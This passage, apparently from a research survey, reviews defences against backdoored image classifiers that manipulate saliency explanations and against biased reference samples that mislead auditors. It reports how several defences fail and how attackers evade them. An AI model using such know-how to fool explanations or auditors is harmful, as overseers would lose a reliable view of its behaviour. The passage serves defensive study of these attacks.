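Baniecki and Biecek's 2023 survey found no defence that clearly addressed attacks through training data, triggers or reference samples. Partial defences have appeared since, but several obvious remedies fail, each for a different reason.

A developer can defend against poisoned training examples by inspecting the data before training, but Noppel and Wressnegger know of no work that does this specifically to protect explanations. Many methods find examples that damage predictions, but the poison here keeps its correct labels and looks natural. Some data-cleaning methods compute a saliency map for every training example, group similar maps and look for groups that highlight something irrelevant. An attacker who can falsify maps might evade them. Searching for clusters of near-duplicates seems more promising, since the attack depends on surrounding one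 picture with similar ones. Nobody appears to have tested this against Zhang and colleagues' examples.

Methods for detecting triggers have been tested more. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that pushes pictures of any kind into one class. As expected, it flagged none of Fang and Choromanska's networks, because their triggers don't change the predicted class. Activation clustering checks whether clean and triggered pictures form separate groups inside the network. In most cases the groups overlapped too much to tell apart, and the method also needs examples with the trigger, which a buyer rarely has.

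Fine-pruning removes the units that respond least to clean pictures, since these may encode the backdoor. Noppel and Wressnegger expected this kind of treatment to remove backdoors in explanations, but were less sure about backdoors that preserve predictions. In Fang and Choromanska's tests, the border attack survived until pruning had also damaged accuracy, and pruning sometimes made the other version more successful.

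Their verdict that smoothing the input is "ineffective" is too strong. Smoothing could not remove the photo filter from the bird pictures, but it disturbed the moiré pattern on X-rays. The table gives fooling success rates in per cent before and after smoothing.

| Explanation method | Border highlighted | Top scores lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 83.7 → 17.5 | 88.0 → 53.8 |
| Plain gradient | 75.0 → 19.6 | 63.1 → 27.1 |
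| VisualBackProp | 94.0 → 15.7 | 99.2 → 73.7 |

Smoothing reduced the networks' ability to rank diseased pictures above healthy ones by 0.01 to 0.02. A hospital might accept that loss to eliminate most border maps, but smoothing helped less against lowered top scores, which are harder to spot by eye. Part of the remaining rate may also come from the smoothing itself, because it changes the picture that the method explains.

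SentiNet uses Grad-CAM to search for triggers. It cuts out the highlighted region, pastes it onto clean pictures and checks whether they then get the same prediction. Noppel and colleagues used its measurements to separate pictures with and without a trigger, and got at least 97% right for an ordinary backdoor but at most 66% for full disguise, when guessing would give 50%. The highlighted region almost never contained the trigger, so SentiNet was testing the wrong part of the picture. A similar defence, Februus, failed too. The sliding black box that Subramanya and colleagues used on hidden patches avoids this weakness, because it doesn't rely on the map that the attacker has trained the model to produce.

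Noppel and colleagues suggest comparing several explanation methods, since their attacks rarely carried over from one to another. This would catch an attacker who targeted only one method, but Fang and Choromanska had already trained networks that each fooled Grad-CAM, plain gradients and VisualBackProp at once. These networks were about as accurate as those trained to fool a single method.

Noppel and colleagues found that backdoors of this kind change a network's weights more than ordinary backdoors do, so resetting parts of the network that are easy to replace may help. Normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers, are one option because a buyer can recompute their averages and spreads from clean pictures without retraining. For example, if such a layer multiplies a trigger's signal of 1 by 10, and the next unit reacts to anything above 5, changing the factor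 to 2 would stop the reaction. Resetting these layers could also disturb useful signals, and it can't help networks without them, including the standard VGG19. None of the four defences that Fang and Choromanska tested uses this method.

The natural way to check for a biased reference sample is to compare it with the full data. Laberge and colleagues gave their auditor the model's outputs for everyone and two statistical tests, one comparing the distribution of the sample's outputs with that of the full data and the other comparing the averages. The tests raised false alarms at most 5% of the time, as intended, but consistently missed the biased samples. This was partly because the company knew which tests the auditor would use and kept only sampling schemes that those tests flagged in fewer than 10% of trial runs.

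In the hiring example, such tests find nothing because they compare outputs, and all the men have an output of 4. Comparing qualifications would immediately reveal that the men without points are missing from the sample. Laberge and colleagues' auditor could not do this because the company refused to share everyone's records, citing privacy. The company could instead commit to its full dataset in advance and let random numbers from both sides pick the records, as Yadav and colleagues do for the altered copies in LIME. The auditor would then see only 200 people's records, and the company could not choose which.

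An auditor who can query the model can expose the bias without a reference sample by using the earlier test of switching a single field. Changing only the woman's gender raises her output from 0 to 4.
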